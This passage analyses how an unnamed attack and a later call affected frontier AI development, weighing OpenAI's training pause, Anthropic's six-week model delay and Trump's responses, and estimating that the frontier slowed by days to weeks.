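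OpenAI would very likely have paused training after the attack even without safety advocates outside the company. Trump might also have signed some kind of accord to calm voters, though perhaps one without outside evaluators. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model, by contrast, probably depended on what its leaders and staff believe, because a purely commercial company with no incident of its own to investigate would have had little reason to wait. Whether the delay is an achievement of safety advocates depends on whether Amodei counts as one, and on this question he has acted like one.

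Development has slowed slightly. OpenAI lost about two weeks of training on one model, and Anthropic will lose at least six weeks on another unless it makes up the time. The effect on the best model in the world will be smaller, because Google has announced no delay and any lead that Anthropic gives up is likely to be short. A reasonable guess is that the whole frontier will be delayed by a few days to a few weeks. The waiting period adds less than that until a law lengthens it and applies it to everyone.

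The call pushed towards slower development. Trump responded with new promises to beat China, which pushed the other way, but he had been making such promises for years, and no company is known to have sped up because of the new ones.
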